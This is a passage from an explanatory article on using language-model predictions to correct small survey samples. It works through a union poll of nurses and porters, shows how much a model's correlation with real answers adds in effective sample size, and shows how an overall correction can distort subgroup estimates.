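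| Model's prediction: nurses / porters | Everyone | Sample | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% / 58% | 60% | 60.4% | 52 + (60 − 60.4) = 51.6% |
| 70% / 50% | 60% | 62% | 52 + (60 − 62) = 50% |

Both models overestimate overall support by ten points, and the correction removes nearly all of that error. But the first model barely improves on the poll, because it hardly distinguishes nurses from porters. The second predicts the difference between them correctly, so it can correct for the extra nurses in the sample. The overall level of support comes from people's answers, and a model improves the estimate only if it predicts how members differ.

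This fits the results of Krsteski and colleagues, where correction removed most of the error but made the estimates only slightly more precise than the 100 real answers alone. Even the largest gain, for the diet question, equaled adding 14 respondents. Their abstract gives the error from simulation alone as 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline without a language model. That baseline used people's diets from the previous day and random answers to the two opinion questions. The lowest average error for a language model was about 35%.

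The mathematics explains why the gains are small. If a model's predictions have a correlation of r with individuals' real answers, and λ has its best value, then for a large group the correction is worth

1 / (1 − r²) − 1

in extra sample size. A correlation of 0.25 is worth about 7%. The best fine-tuned model in the Korean survey by Choi and colleagues had a correlation of 0.37 with people's scores, which would be worth about 16%. To be as useful as doubling the sample, a model would need a correlation of about 0.71.

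An overall correction can also make a subgroup's figures less accurate. In the example, the correction lowered the first model's estimate by 8.4 points, from 60% to 51.6%. If the officers take 8.4 points off each group's prediction, the porters' figure improves from 58% to 49.6%, but the nurses' figure moves from 62%, which was nearly right, to 53.6%. Krsteski and colleagues found the same kind of effect in the diet survey, where the error fell for six of the seven subgroups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

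The officers could avoid this by correcting each group with its own members' answers, but they would need enough respondents in each group. With 50 porters in the sample, the standard error for porters is about 7 percentage points, and the model in the first row would reduce it only slightly. If a decision depends on what porters want, the officers should ask more porters. They should also include an open question in the poll, since members may want something that nobody thought to ask the model about.
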